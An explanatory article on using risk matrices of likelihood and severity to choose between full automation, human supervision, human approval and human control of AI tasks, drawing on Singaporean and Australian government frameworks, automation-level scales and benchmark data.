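# Using a Risk Matrix to Decide What AI Should Automate, Assist With or Leave to People

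## What the grid decides, and where the idea came from

A risk matrix is a table with the likelihood of harm on one axis and the severity of harm on the other. Safety engineers use them to rate hazards. In the past decade, writers on artificial intelligence have also applied them to dividing work between AI and people. A manager scores a task on both axes and uses its position on the grid to decide how much of the task an AI system should do and how much a person should keep.

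A law firm has three jobs to hand out: booking a restaurant table for a client lunch, driving a partner to the courthouse, and getting a brief to the court by five o'clock. AI products exist for all three, but the firm would be foolish to treat them alike because their errors have such different consequences. A botched booking leaves four people looking for another restaurant. A steering error on a fast road can kill someone within a second or two. If a brief cites a nonexistent case, the error does no harm before filing, and a colleague might still catch it. Once the firm has filed the brief, the error can lose the client the argument and ruin the lawyer's reputation.

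### Three levels and their loop labels

Under full automation, the AI system decides and acts without a person approving or supervising the individual case. For example, a booking agent could pick the restaurant, reserve the table and put the firm's lunch in everyone's calendar. Under augmentation, the AI system does part of the work, and a person either approves each result or supervises and can take over. Under human control, a person decides and acts, and AI at most supplies information, as when a lawyer looks up a procedural rule with a search tool and writes the brief herself.

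Those two forms of augmentation suit different tasks. A drafted brief can wait for a signature, but a car that keeps itself in its lane corrects its steering too often for a driver to approve each correction. The driver instead watches the road and takes the wheel if something goes wrong.

Guidance on AI often describes this difference in terms of loops. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework Second Edition* (2020), from Singapore's privacy regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), defines three arrangements. A human is in the loop if no decision can take effect unless that person actively approves it. A human over the loop monitors the system and can take control when something unexpected happens. When the human is out of the loop, nobody oversees how decisions are carried out or can override them.

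| Level | Loop label | What the person does | In the law firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Human-out-of-the-loop | Nothing in the individual case | The system books the table |
| Augmentation by supervision | Human-over-the-loop | Monitors and can intervene | The car steers while the driver watches |
| Augmentation by approval | Human-in-the-loop | Approves each result before it takes effect | A lawyer checks and files a drafted brief |
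| Human control | No exact equivalent | Decides and acts | A lawyer writes the brief |

The two vocabularies differ in the last row. PDPC describes the human in the loop as keeping full control while the AI provides only recommendations or input, and gives the example of a doctor who uses AI to find possible diagnoses for an unfamiliar condition and then makes the decision. That description covers a lawyer who asks a chatbot for background before writing, but also one who signs a brief written entirely by the system, which most people would call augmentation. The difference matters a good deal for risk, because the first lawyer can catch an error as she reasons through the brief, while the second has to find it in a finished and probably fluent text. It is therefore safest to use "human-in-the-loop" as the name of a rule about approval, without implying how much of the thinking the person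 did.

The out-of-the-loop label can mislead because a person may still make one of the decisions involved. PDPC's *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020), a short guide to the same framework, uses recommendation engines as the example and treats a wrong recommendation as no serious problem because the customer can turn it down. The customer therefore decides whether to buy, but nobody oversees which products are shown. An organisation has to specify which decision it means before it can attach any label. For example, a booking agent that lists four restaurants and one that reserves a table at the first of them may run on the same software, but they belong at different levels.

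### Risk as two quantities

In the European Union's AI Act, risk means the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm. The definition doesn't specify how to combine them. One way is to multiply them, which gives the expected loss. A one-in-ten chance of losing €20 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing €2 million both have an expected loss of €2, but few managers would handle them the same way. A grid distinguishes them because it records probability and severity on separate axes.

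The plainest grid has four cells. Here the law firm has placed its tasks by guesswork, and has split the booking in two:

| | Low likelihood of harm | High likelihood of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **High severity** | Steering a car on a clear road | Filing a drafted brief that nobody has checked |
| **Low severity** | Booking through a restaurant's website | Booking by automated phone call in a noisy restaurant |

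The firm would have to replace the guesses with evidence about its own booking agent, car and drafting tool. Even with that evidence, somebody has to write an instruction in each cell. Safety engineers write in a rating, while the people who adapted the grid for AI write in a degree of human involvement, an idea they took from another profession.

### The safety engineers' table

The American military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, contains a developed form of the risk matrix. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) reproduce it in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, which examines when people should trust autonomous systems in space. The rows show likelihood, from frequent through probable, occasional and remote to improbable, with a last row for eliminated hazards. The columns show severity, from catastrophic through critical and marginal to negligible. Each cell carries a rating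 of high, serious, medium or low. A catastrophic hazard rates high if it is occasional, serious if it is remote, and medium if it is improbable. A negligible hazard that occurs frequently also rates medium.

In that last pair, someone chose to give an improbable catastrophe and a constant nuisance the same rating, though no calculation required it. NASA's matrix also involves choices. It grades consequences on five levels, separately for performance, human safety, assets, schedule and cost.

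A risk rating does not determine whether a person or a machine should be in control. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the acceptable risk of failure may differ between two space missions. They suggest operating modes with different safety margins, or more rigorous checking of the system before use, neither of which returns the decision to a person. The part of the military standard most like the later AI grids is a separate scheme that grades software by how severe a failure would be and how much control the software has, up to autonomous control.

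### Scales of automation

The other tradition began with the division of labour between people and machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely operate undersea vehicles, particularly their manipulators and sensors. They argued that undersea systems need conservative design because unreliability has such serious consequences there, and they favoured modest computer aids, with people keeping at least the higher-level planning and decisions. Later researchers adopted the report's ten-level scale, which runs from a person working alone to a computer that acts without telling anyone.

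Feldt, de Oliveira Neto and Torkar (2018), in *Ways of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Software Engineering*, set out all ten. In condensed form, with a rough match to the terms above, they are:

| Level | Who does what | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person considers the alternatives, decides and acts | Human control |
| 2–4 | The computer offers alternatives, and at level 4 suggests one; the person decides and acts | Between human control and augmentation |
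| 5 | The computer suggests an option and carries it out if the person approves | Augmentation by approval |
| 6 | The computer decides, and the person can veto the decision before it takes effect | Augmentation by supervision |
| 7–10 | The computer decides and acts; it informs the person afterwards (7), on request (8) or at its own discretion (9 and 10) | Full automation |

Singapore's human-in-the-loop category covers levels 2 to 5 of the older scale, so it blurs distinctions that the scale makes. The older scale has a weakness too, because its single ranking wrongly suggests that every step towards automation takes control away from people. For example, a driver whose car can brake by itself in an emergency has more automation than before but still does all the ordinary driving.

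Supervising automated systems was also a job decades before the current AI systems. The American National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which operators have very high responsibility and very little to do. A driver watching a car steer itself is in much the same position.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a model for choosing what to automate and how far. Their primary criterion was the effect on the people who work with the machine, including their mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Their secondary criteria included the reliability of the automation and the risks of its decisions and actions. The two axes of the later grid closely match these secondary criteria, because an unreliable system makes harm more likely and the consequences of a decision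 determine how severe the harm is. An organisation that relies on the grid alone therefore puts the secondary criteria first and leaves out the primary ones. This omission matters wherever the safeguard is a human supervisor, who may well grow complacent.

Feldt and colleagues connected the ten levels to risk differently. They argued that risk rises with the level of automation because more autonomy for the AI leaves people less time to reverse a decision. They thought risk also rises as AI moves from the software development process into the product and then into the running system, where mistakes are harder to undo. They advised companies new to a technology to start low on both scales and move up as they gain experience.

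Here the level of automation is a cause of risk, whereas on the grid it is a response to risk. Both views are reasonable, but an organisation that mixes them will reason in a circle, rating a task as safe because a person checks it and then removing the person because the task is rated safe. It can avoid this by first scoring the task as if no safeguard existed, which gives the inherent risk, then choosing a level of automation, and then scoring the residual risk.

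### How the two traditions met

Vasant Dhar, a professor of information systems at New York University, brought the two together for business readers in May 2016. In *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To*, Dhar (2016) plotted decision problems by how predictable they are and how serious each error is, then drew a frontier between those fit for machines and those fit for people. Engineers had been publishing frameworks for delegating decisions to algorithms for years, although Dhar complained that none existed. His was simpler than theirs and put the consequences of mistakes at the centre.

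The version with the loop labels came from Singapore. PDPC's *Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Personal Data* (2018), published that June, contains a "decision matrix" for the probability and severity of harm to consumers. It also presents the in-, over- and out-of-the-loop models, which PDPC adapted from a 2014 law review article by Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale on automated scoring of individuals. Singapore's matrix and Dhar's map are therefore about two years apart. The four cells of probability and severity appear again in PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework First Edition* (2019), which Singapore launched at Davos that January. Secondary sources sometimes credit the matrix to the framework's 2020 second edition, but PDPC did not list it among the changes made for that edition.

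Support for both grids comes mostly from practical experience. Dhar drew on 25 years of building prediction systems in finance, healthcare, education and sports. PDPC consulted government agencies and technology companies, and later added examples of firms that had used its framework. This experience can show that managers find a grid usable, but not that they choose better with one, which would require comparing decisions made with and without it.

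The matrix stayed much the same from 2019 to 2020, but the meaning of its middle label, "human-over-the-loop", changed twice between 2018 and 2020. In 2018 PDPC used it for a person who has already made a choice and relies on the system for ways to carry it out. In the first edition (2019), it meant a person who can adjust parameters while the algorithm runs. In the second edition (2020), it meant a supervisor who can take over when the system fails. PDPC's example each time was a driver using satellite navigation. This fits the first definition well but the last one badly, because a driver who follows a suggested route never handed over the driving. Anyone comparing documents from those years should check which definition each one uses.

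In the second edition, PDPC describes the grid's axes, probability and severity, as two of the more important factors. It adds that an organisation may need to consider others, including whether the harm is physical and whether it is reversible.

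## Scoring how severe an error would be and how likely it is

Severity includes whether a harm is physical and whether it can be undone, so an organisation can score both without adding a third axis to the grid. But a single severity score then combines several factors. Likelihood also combines several, since it depends on how often the AI system makes a mistake, how often somebody catches the mistake in time, and how many cases the system handles. A team that scores either axis without assessing its factors separately is mostly guessing.

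### What makes an error severe

To score severity, a team needs to know whom an error would harm, what kind of harm it would cause, whether that harm is reversible, what recourse those affected would have, and how many people it would reach. Singapore and Australia have both published tables that help with this, but the tables have opposite starting points.

Singapore starts from the machine. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) regulates telecoms and media and also publishes guidance on AI. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) deals with agents, which are AI systems that plan and take a series of actions towards a goal that a user sets. Version 1.5, from May 2026, lists five factors that affect severity:

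| Factor | Example of lower severity | Example of higher severity |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error in the field | Summarising internal meetings | Carrying out financial transactions |
| Access to sensitive data | Public information only | Personal data about customers |
| Access to external systems | Internal tools only | Sending data to outside services, where it could leak |
| Scope of actions | Reading a database | Changing a database, or operating any program on a computer |
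| Reversibility | Scheduling a meeting | Emailing people outside the organisation |

An engineer can fill in most of this from the agent's list of permissions, which makes it quick and fairly objective. It gives much less information about the people affected. An agent that can edit one calendar has the same permissions whether the calendar belongs to a barber or a cancer clinic, and only the first factor distinguishes the two cases.

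The *Appendix* to the AI impact assessment tool from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency describes five levels of consequence, from insignificant to severe, for eight kinds of harm, including exclusion from public services, discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to the government's reputation. For direct harm to people, businesses or the environment, an insignificant consequence is a glitch that routine measures can fix. A major consequence involves significant harm with distress and possibly lasting damage, and a severe one involves profound harm to broad segments of the public.

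The levels are based on the assumption that the seriousness of a harm and the number of people affected rise together. A problem with access to services is minor if it is brief and affects some people, and severe if it is irreversible and affects most users. The assumption often holds, but if a patient dies because of one missed appointment, the harm is as serious as possible and affects one family. The current table has no descriptor for a single death. The pilot version, in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence rating advice*, had an extra row for AI that influences decisions, where the agency rated danger to lives as severe.

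A team can score how badly an error would harm each person separately from how many people it would affect, then keep the higher score. Similarly, under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment*, the highest rating in any of the eight categories becomes the overall rating. Assessors who are unsure or disagree about a rating must choose the higher one. The agency also warns assessors that they may lack the background to appreciate risks to marginalised groups, and tells them to consider those groups' perspectives.

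In the row for reputation, severe consequences include a minister expressing a loss of confidence in the agency. When the highest rating in any row becomes the overall score, a project could therefore score high because an error might embarrass a minister, even if the public would barely notice it. Recording whose harm produced the score helps in choosing safeguards, since one that protects a minister may not protect a patient.

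Recourse is easy to confuse with reversibility. A government office can reverse a wrongly refused benefit by paying it, but only if the claimant finds out about the refusal, realises it was a mistake, and has somewhere to appeal. Neither country's table lists recourse as a separate factor. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the AI impact assessment tool* (2025) covers it under fairness, requiring that people be able to challenge decisions involving AI. A team using either table should consider recourse when scoring severity, since an error that nobody can contest tends to last.

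### One wrong appointment, scored twice

Suppose an agent books an appointment for the wrong Tuesday, three weeks later than it should be. The appointment could be for a haircut or for a hospital examination of a patient with suspected cancer.

| | Haircut | Hospital examination |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | A customer | A patient who may be seriously ill |
| Kind of harm | Annoyance | Delayed diagnosis and treatment |
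| Reversibility | The salon finds another slot | The hospital finds another slot, but the lost weeks are gone |
| Recourse | The customer complains or goes elsewhere | The patient may not know that the date is wrong |
| Reach | One person | One patient, and perhaps another who could have used the slot |

On the Australian scale, the haircut is a minor consequence at most. The examination is arguably major, because the damage may last. IMDA gives scheduling meetings as an example of an easily reversed action, but elsewhere notes that a wrong medical appointment may affect a patient's health. Both statements are true, because anyone can correct the calendar entry in a few seconds, but the correction may not undo the harm. Reversibility has to mean that the harm can be reversed, which can't be determined from the agent's permissions.

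The team also shouldn't score an error as severe just because the booking is for a hospital. Many hospital appointments are routine check-ups that can wait three weeks, while some haircuts, such as one on the morning of a wedding, can't be delayed. If errors within one task vary this much in severity, the team can split the task and score urgent referrals separately from routine visits. Otherwise it has to score every booking as if it were the most serious plausible one, and may have clerks book check-ups that the agent could safely handle.

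### Turning an error rate into a likelihood

The number of harmful errors is roughly the number of cases times the error rate per case times the share of errors that nobody catches. Vendors usually advertise the error rate, often expressed as accuracy, but it is the least informative of the three on its own.

An agent that is right 98% of the time makes 20,000 errors a year if it handles a million cases. If somebody catches nine in ten of them, 2,000 still take effect. A salon chain might accept 2,000 wrong haircut bookings in a year, but a health service could hardly accept 2,000 wrong dates for cancer examinations.

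The average also doesn't show how quickly errors occur. Staff have time to notice a pattern when twenty thousand errors are spread over a year, but a faulty software update can produce thousands in an afternoon. IMDA warns that agents act so quickly that oversight may not stop an unauthorised action before it does harm.

Australia's matrix shows why a team has to choose its unit before it scores anything. The ratings below come from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment*, part of the pilot, and the percentages from the pilot's advice on ratings:

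| Likelihood | Insignificant | Minor | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Almost certain** (91% and above) | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| **Likely** (61–90%) | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| **Possible** (31–60%) | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| **Unlikely** (5–30%) | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| **Rare** (under 5%) | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

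An agent that gets 2% of its bookings wrong belongs in the bottom row if the team scores a single booking. But the matrix's percentages describe the chance that a risk occurs "within the foreseeable future". Over 120 bookings, the chance of at least one error is about 91%, which puts the same agent in the top row. The risk rating then rises from low to medium for the haircut and from medium to high for the hospital examination.

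Both units are legitimate, but the two axes have to use the same one. If likelihood covers a year of bookings, severity has to cover everything that goes wrong in that year. Scoring per case with these bands gives especially strange results for unreliable systems, since an agent that fails at one task in five would count as "unlikely" to fail. The bands also put a 4% chance and a one-in-a-million chance in the same row, and any sorting into categories causes this kind of distortion.

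Where no error rate exists yet, a team can at least judge which way the risk leans. IMDA lists five factors that make an error more likely:

- The agent has more autonomy, for example because it chooses its own steps instead of following a set procedure.
- The task is complex, with many steps or a lot of analysis at each one.
- The agent is exposed to external systems, such as web pages that may contain hidden instructions meant to hijack it.
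- An outside company provides or runs the agent, so the organisation can't see fully how it works.
- The system is complex, for example because several agents interact.

Access to external systems therefore counts toward both severity and likelihood, for separate reasons. The agent can do harm through an outside system, and an attacker can reach the agent through one. But the factors show only whether a risk goes up or down. A hospital couldn't use them to work out whether its agent gets 2% or 0.02% of dates wrong.

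### Long tasks and short tests

An agent usually takes several steps to complete a task. To arrange an examination, it may read a referral, look up the patient, check several calendars, choose a slot and send a letter. If a task has 50 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the agent has about a 60% chance of getting them all right (0.99^50). To complete 99% of such tasks, it would need to get each step right about 99.98% of the time.

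The calculation assumes that the steps fail independently and that one failure ruins the task, but either assumption can be wrong. A capable agent may notice that a date is in the past and correct it, which makes the true figure better than 60%. But one mistake can also make later steps worse. In IMDA's example, an agent invents an inventory figure, which leads to orders for far too much or too little stock elsewhere in the supply chain. The 60% is therefore more useful as a warning about long tasks, and a team still has to test the whole task from start to finish.

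If the hospital runs 300 trial bookings and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be 1%. At that rate, 300 bookings would all be error-free about 5% of the time. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which says that after *n* trials without a failure, the error rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by *n*, at 95% confidence, or 1% for 300 trials.

If a hospital runs 300 trials and sees no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 10,000 errors over a million cases. To rule out a rate above one in a thousand, the hospital would need about 3,000 trials without an error, and for one in a million it would need about 3 million. If one error turns up in the 300 trials, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 1.6%. For high-severity tasks, a few weeks of successful trials are therefore much weaker evidence of safety than they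 seem.

The rule also works only if the trials resemble live use. If the hospital tests its agent on tidy referrals and then gives it handwritten ones, the 1% ceiling no longer applies.

### Why benchmark scores may not carry over

Most organisations don't run thousands of trials of their own, so they may be tempted to use a figure from a public benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. The best-known measure for long tasks comes from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people with the relevant expertise take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

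A 50% success rate is far too low for a hospital, or even a salon, so the 80% horizon is more useful. It can be much shorter than the 50% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR put the model's 50% horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, then the highest on record, but its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. The model did better than its predecessors on very long tasks, but a buyer who needed 80% reliability would have gained little by switching to it.

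The gap is also wider than the 50-step calculation would predict. If the model failed at a constant rate per minute of work, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would mean an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. The measured 80% horizon is 27 minutes, so length is probably only part of the explanation, and the model probably fails at some fairly short tasks while completing some very long ones. An organisation therefore can't make a task safe just by keeping it short.

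Those figures date from late 2025 and from METR's first set of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. Those margins can be very wide. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. The model, which dates from February 2026 and has since been overtaken by newer ones, had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had no good way to find its upper limit.

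A more basic problem is that the tasks differ from ordinary work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the original tasks all involved software engineering or research, and that AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task. Lee adds that benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while real tasks often depend on other people and have goals that change. For example, a patient may call back to say that she can no longer come on Thursdays.

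There is some evidence that this matters in practice. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could handle with 80% success grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. These data cover one company's research work, so they don't give a correction factor for anybody else. The difference could even go in the opposite direction for a narrow job, such as booking through one salon's website. The hospital would learn more by letting the agent propose dates for a few months while clerks keep booking, then counting the disagreements that turn out to be the agent's mistakes.

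### Separating failure from harm

Such a trial measures how often the agent fails, but not how often a failure would reach a patient. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, separate the two in a formula for the expected loss per decision:

**Expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]**

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm, given the level of automation A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average loss when harm occurs. The authors call the framework Bayesian because an organisation can update the probabilities as it collects data on incidents.

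The automation score, A, is the highest of three scores: who has the authority to decide, how hard it is to override the system, and how slowly people detect a failure. A system that needs a person's approval gets 0.5 for authority, but A can still be close to 1 if nobody can stop the system once it has started.

In one worked example, a lender uses AI to assess 1,000 credit applications a month. The system fails in 3% of cases, and each harmful failure costs $50,000 on average.

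| | High automation (A = 0.9) | Low automation (A = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that lead to harm | 85% | 15% |
| Expected loss per decision | $1,275 | $225 |
| Harmful failures per month | 25.5 | 4.5 |
| Expected loss per month | $1,275,000 | $225,000 |

The AI model is equally accurate in both columns. The whole difference of $1,050,000 a month comes from people stopping failures before they do harm, so an organisation that looked only at the model's accuracy score would miss it. If the extra oversight costs $100,000 a month, the lender is $950,000 a month better off.

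The numbers are invented, however, and the most important one is the assumption that reviewers catch 85% of failures. Studies would have to measure whether real reviewers come close to that. The formula itself doesn't need testing, because it follows from the rules of probability if its assumptions hold. These include that harm occurs only when the system fails and that the level of automation doesn't affect how often the system fails.

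The paper's only real case is Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in August 2012 after a faulty software deployment. Srivastava and Sah assume a maximum exposure of $500 million and a 90% chance that a failure would lead to harm, then work backwards from the loss to a 98% probability of failure per deployment. This doesn't work as a test of the formula because the $440 million is what the firm lost on one day, whereas the formula is about average losses. The calculation would give 98% even if Knight Capital had deployed software 50 times before without trouble.

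Their comparison of remedies rests on similar assumptions. Stronger oversight cuts the expected loss to about $74 million, and better testing cuts it to $45 million. Testing therefore does better in their own example, although they argue that organisations spend too little on oversight. They leave empirical validation to future work and estimate that it would take more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with low automation. Validation would also need a count of deployments, because a rate can't be calculated from incident reports alone.

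The framework is still useful as a list of what to measure. To estimate the first two terms separately, an organisation needs tests with known answers or a log of near misses, which are failures that somebody caught before they took effect. If a hospital records only complaints from patients who turned up on the wrong day, it can't tell whether the agent rarely makes mistakes or a careful clerk is correcting them.

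### Autonomy on both sides of the decision

Srivastava and Sah assume that automation doesn't change the failure rate, while IMDA lists autonomy as a cause of errors. Under IMDA's list, using a grid to decide how much autonomy to allow is circular again, because the likelihood of an error depends partly on how much autonomy the system has.

Two teams could follow the same instructions to score a hospital booking agent and each recommend the arrangement that the other team scored. If one team assumes that a clerk approves each booking, it may score harm as rare and conclude that the agent can work alone. If the other assumes that the agent works alone, it may score harm as likely and conclude that a clerk should approve each booking.

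IMDA says that an agent's autonomy depends mainly on its instructions and on the level of human involvement. Instructions affect the probability of failure, because an agent that chooses its own steps will probably make more mistakes than one that follows a fixed procedure. A clerk's approval doesn't make the agent more accurate, but it stops some failures from reaching patients. The team can therefore settle the agent's instructions first, include their effect in the error rate, and account for human approval later.

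This also makes the independence assumption more plausible, though not safe to rely on. Srivastava and Sah concede that Knight Capital's high automation may have discouraged thorough testing, in which case the level of automation would have raised the failure rate.

One company in IMDA's case studies avoided this circularity in another way. Dayos, which sells software for automating office work, scored each type of IT request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The last item records whether oversight is possible, not whether it is already in place, so it can be scored before deciding how much oversight to use. But none of the three items covers how often the agent gets a request wrong, so the scores are closer to a ranking by severity than to a position on a risk matrix.

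### Inherent risk first, then residual risk at each level

In a 2024 pilot, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency had officials from 21 agencies test draft guidance that told them to rate each risk after accounting for any mitigations. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations*, 43% of survey responses about which sections were challenging mentioned the risk assessment. The agency concluded that judging a risk and the effectiveness of its treatment together made subjective or inconsistent ratings more likely, and it dropped the approach.

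The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI impact assessment tool*, which replaced the pilot, starts with inherent risk. By 15 December 2026, agencies must apply the assessment requirement to AI uses covered by the government's policy. The reasoning for scoring inherent risk first is sound, but it rests on feedback from a short pilot that mostly involved low-risk uses. The agency has not shown that officials agree more often when they score in this order.

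The agency's definition also allows circular reasoning, because it treats inherent risk as the risk with only "existing baseline or standard controls" in place. If clerks already check every appointment letter, a hospital could call that a standard control, score the inherent risk as low, and use the score to justify removing the clerks. An inherent score used to choose a level of automation has to leave out every human check that the decision might remove. It can include controls that will stay whatever is decided, such as a text message that reminds patients of the date.

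After the full assessment, officials record the residual risk. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Use case review and next steps* tells them to list each medium or high risk, summarise the controls, and explain how those controls changed the rating. This gives one residual score for the design they already have in mind. To choose between levels of automation, a team has to repeat the exercise for each level it is considering.

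The example below shows the result for a hospital with 10,000 bookings a month. It uses assumed rates: the agent gets 2% of dates wrong, clerks booking by hand get 1% wrong, and patients notice half of the mistakes that reach them.

| Candidate level | Errors made | Left after a clerk's check | Left after patients notice half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 200 | 200 (no check) | 100 |
| Augmentation by supervision | 200 | 160 (clerk catches 20%) | 80 |
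| Augmentation by approval | 200 | 40 (clerk catches 80%) | 20 |
| Human control | 100 | 100 (no second check) | 50 |

The first row is the inherent risk, and the other rows show the risk that would remain under each arrangement. The risk under human control isn't zero, because clerks make mistakes too. A team that compares the agent with perfection instead of with its current clerks will reject systems that would have made patients safer.

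Severity also needs a second score. A supervisor who stops a faulty agent within ten minutes may catch few individual errors but can prevent a bad software update from reaching thousands of patients. The table of averages barely reflects this benefit, even though stopping a runaway system may be the best reason to have a supervisor.

On these figures, approval leaves the fewest wrong appointments, but the hospital would have to pay clerks to read 10,000 bookings a month to find 160 mistakes.

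## How a position on the grid becomes a level of automation

Whether preventing 160 mistakes justifies the clerks' wages depends on how much a mistake harms the hospital and its patients. An organisation therefore needs a rule that turns the two scores into a level of automation, and the published rules differ more than their similar diagrams suggest. Dhar drew a line across his map, while Singapore filled in only part of its matrix. The American military's scheme for software starts from a level of autonomy and sets the amount of testing required. None of these rules weighs the price of a reviewer against the errors she would catch, but a short calculation can make that comparison.

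### Dhar's sloping frontier

The horizontal axis of the map Dhar published in 2016 shows predictability, meaning how much better than chance the best current systems perform. A coin toss is at the left end, with long-term investing close to it. High-frequency trading, card fraud detection and spam filtering are further right. Driverless cars are near the right end because engineers understand the physics of driving well. The vertical axis shows the cost per error, in money or some other unit.

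An upward-sloping line, which Dhar calls the automation frontier, separates problems for machines from problems for people. The worse the consequences of an error, the more predictable a problem has to be before a machine should handle it alone. High-frequency trading is on the machines' side, although its predictions are only slightly better than chance, because an error costs little compared with the benefits of reliable decisions on a large scale. Diabetes prediction is on the human side, and doctors stay involved, because a missed case can lead to the loss of a limb and a false alarm can lead to needless drugs or tests.

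Dhar drew the frontier both as a straight line and as a convex curve, and called the curve more stringent, but he gave no formula for either. Expected loss provides one if predictability can stand in for accuracy, a reading that *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) suggests. Suppose an organisation will accept an expected loss of up to $2 per decision. The highest cost per error it can accept is then $2 divided by the error rate:

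| Accuracy | Highest acceptable cost per error |
|---|---|
| 90% | $20 |
| 98% | $100 |
| 99% | $200 |
| 99.9% | $2,000 |
| 99.99% | $20,000 |

These points form a convex curve that is nearly flat at first and very steep at the end. A straight line from the first point to the last would let a system with 98% accuracy handle decisions whose errors cost about $16,000 each, for an expected loss of about $320 per decision instead of $2. An organisation that sketches its own frontier should therefore expect a curve and be suspicious of a straight line through the middle of the grid.

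Accuracy is an imperfect substitute for predictability, though. If one card payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a filter that approves everything is 99.9% accurate but no better than chance at finding fraud.

A single line also gives only two regions, too few to choose among full automation, augmentation and human control. It puts a doctor who uses a diabetes prediction tool in the same region as one who has never seen it. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* describes JPMorgan Chase using AI for both low-stakes and high-stakes work. The bank uses it to reduce the cost of its call centres, and highly specialised AI applications have cut the cost of verifying clients in its investment bank by 40%. High stakes evidently don't have to rule out using AI, although savings alone can't show that the bank set the right level of human involvement.

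The map also has no axis for how well people do the job. Dhar notes that people typically do no better than chance at long-term investing, so giving such a problem to a person may not improve accuracy.

Dhar kept the two axes in later work. In a 2018 talk, *When Should We Trust Machines?*, he presented a "trust matrix" of how often machines make mistakes and what the mistakes cost. His book *Thinking with Machines* turns the matrix into a "trust heatmap", and Acronym's *BTS*, a newsletter post about the book, reproduces it. The heatmap plots predictability, from random to a sure thing, against the cost of error, from nil to very high, and it keeps the automation frontier. Dhar now describes trust as a trade-off between the likelihood of errors and their cost. People accept high-cost errors if they are improbable enough, and frequent errors if their cost is low enough. This is close to the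 reasoning behind expected loss.

Problems can cross the frontier in either direction. In 2016 Dhar expected better data and algorithms to make problems more predictable, and genomic data to help with diabetes in particular. Errors can also become more harmful, which makes a model less suitable for automation even if it is no less accurate. Acronym's examples are a chatbot that imitates empathy to attract users, which may increase the risk of delusional thinking, and marketing copy that sounds like everyone else's, which may lose a firm its competitive edge.

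### The blank cells in Singapore's matrix

PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) assigns a level of human involvement to cells of its matrix only in an example. An online shop wants to recommend food products automatically, using customers' browsing and purchase histories. PDPC chooses human-out-of-the-loop because customers can turn down a poor recommendation, whether the probability of harm is high or low. The example covers both low-severity cells but does not assign a level to the high-severity ones.

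PDPC's short guide places all three loop labels by merging the axes into one scale of "severity and probability of harm". It puts human-out-of-the-loop at the low end, human-over-the-loop in the middle and human-in-the-loop at the high end. The single scale works if severity and probability are both low or both high. Severe but improbable harms and trivial but frequent ones have no obvious place on it, yet these are the cases for which a manager needs two axes.

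The full framework gives some guidance for the high-severity cells. For safety-critical systems, it recommends that a person be able to take control, with enough information to make meaningful decisions, or that the system be able to shut down safely where human control is impossible. This rules out running such a system with no means of stopping it, but doesn't help an organisation choose between supervising the system and approving each of its decisions.

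IMDA's *Annex C* adds a complication to the food example. The shop's system might keep promoting sugary drinks to the same kind of customer while public concern about diabetes is growing. One lemonade recommendation is harmless, but years of them might not be. *Annex C* suggests adjusting the model to promote fewer sugary drinks, which doesn't require anyone to start approving recommendations. A higher severity score can therefore be a reason to fix the system without changing the level of automation.

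Besides the reversibility of harm, PDPC lists the feasibility of human involvement as a factor. It notes that a human in the loop would be unfeasible in high-speed trading and impractical in a driverless vehicle.

Grab, a Singapore ride-hailing company described in the framework, shows how these factors can affect the decision. It uses AI to match drivers with passengers and makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute. If a person needed ten seconds to check each one, Grab would need more than 800 people checking at any moment. Grab also judged that a poor allocation does little or no harm to life, and chose a human-out-of-the-loop approach while continuing to review the model's performance.

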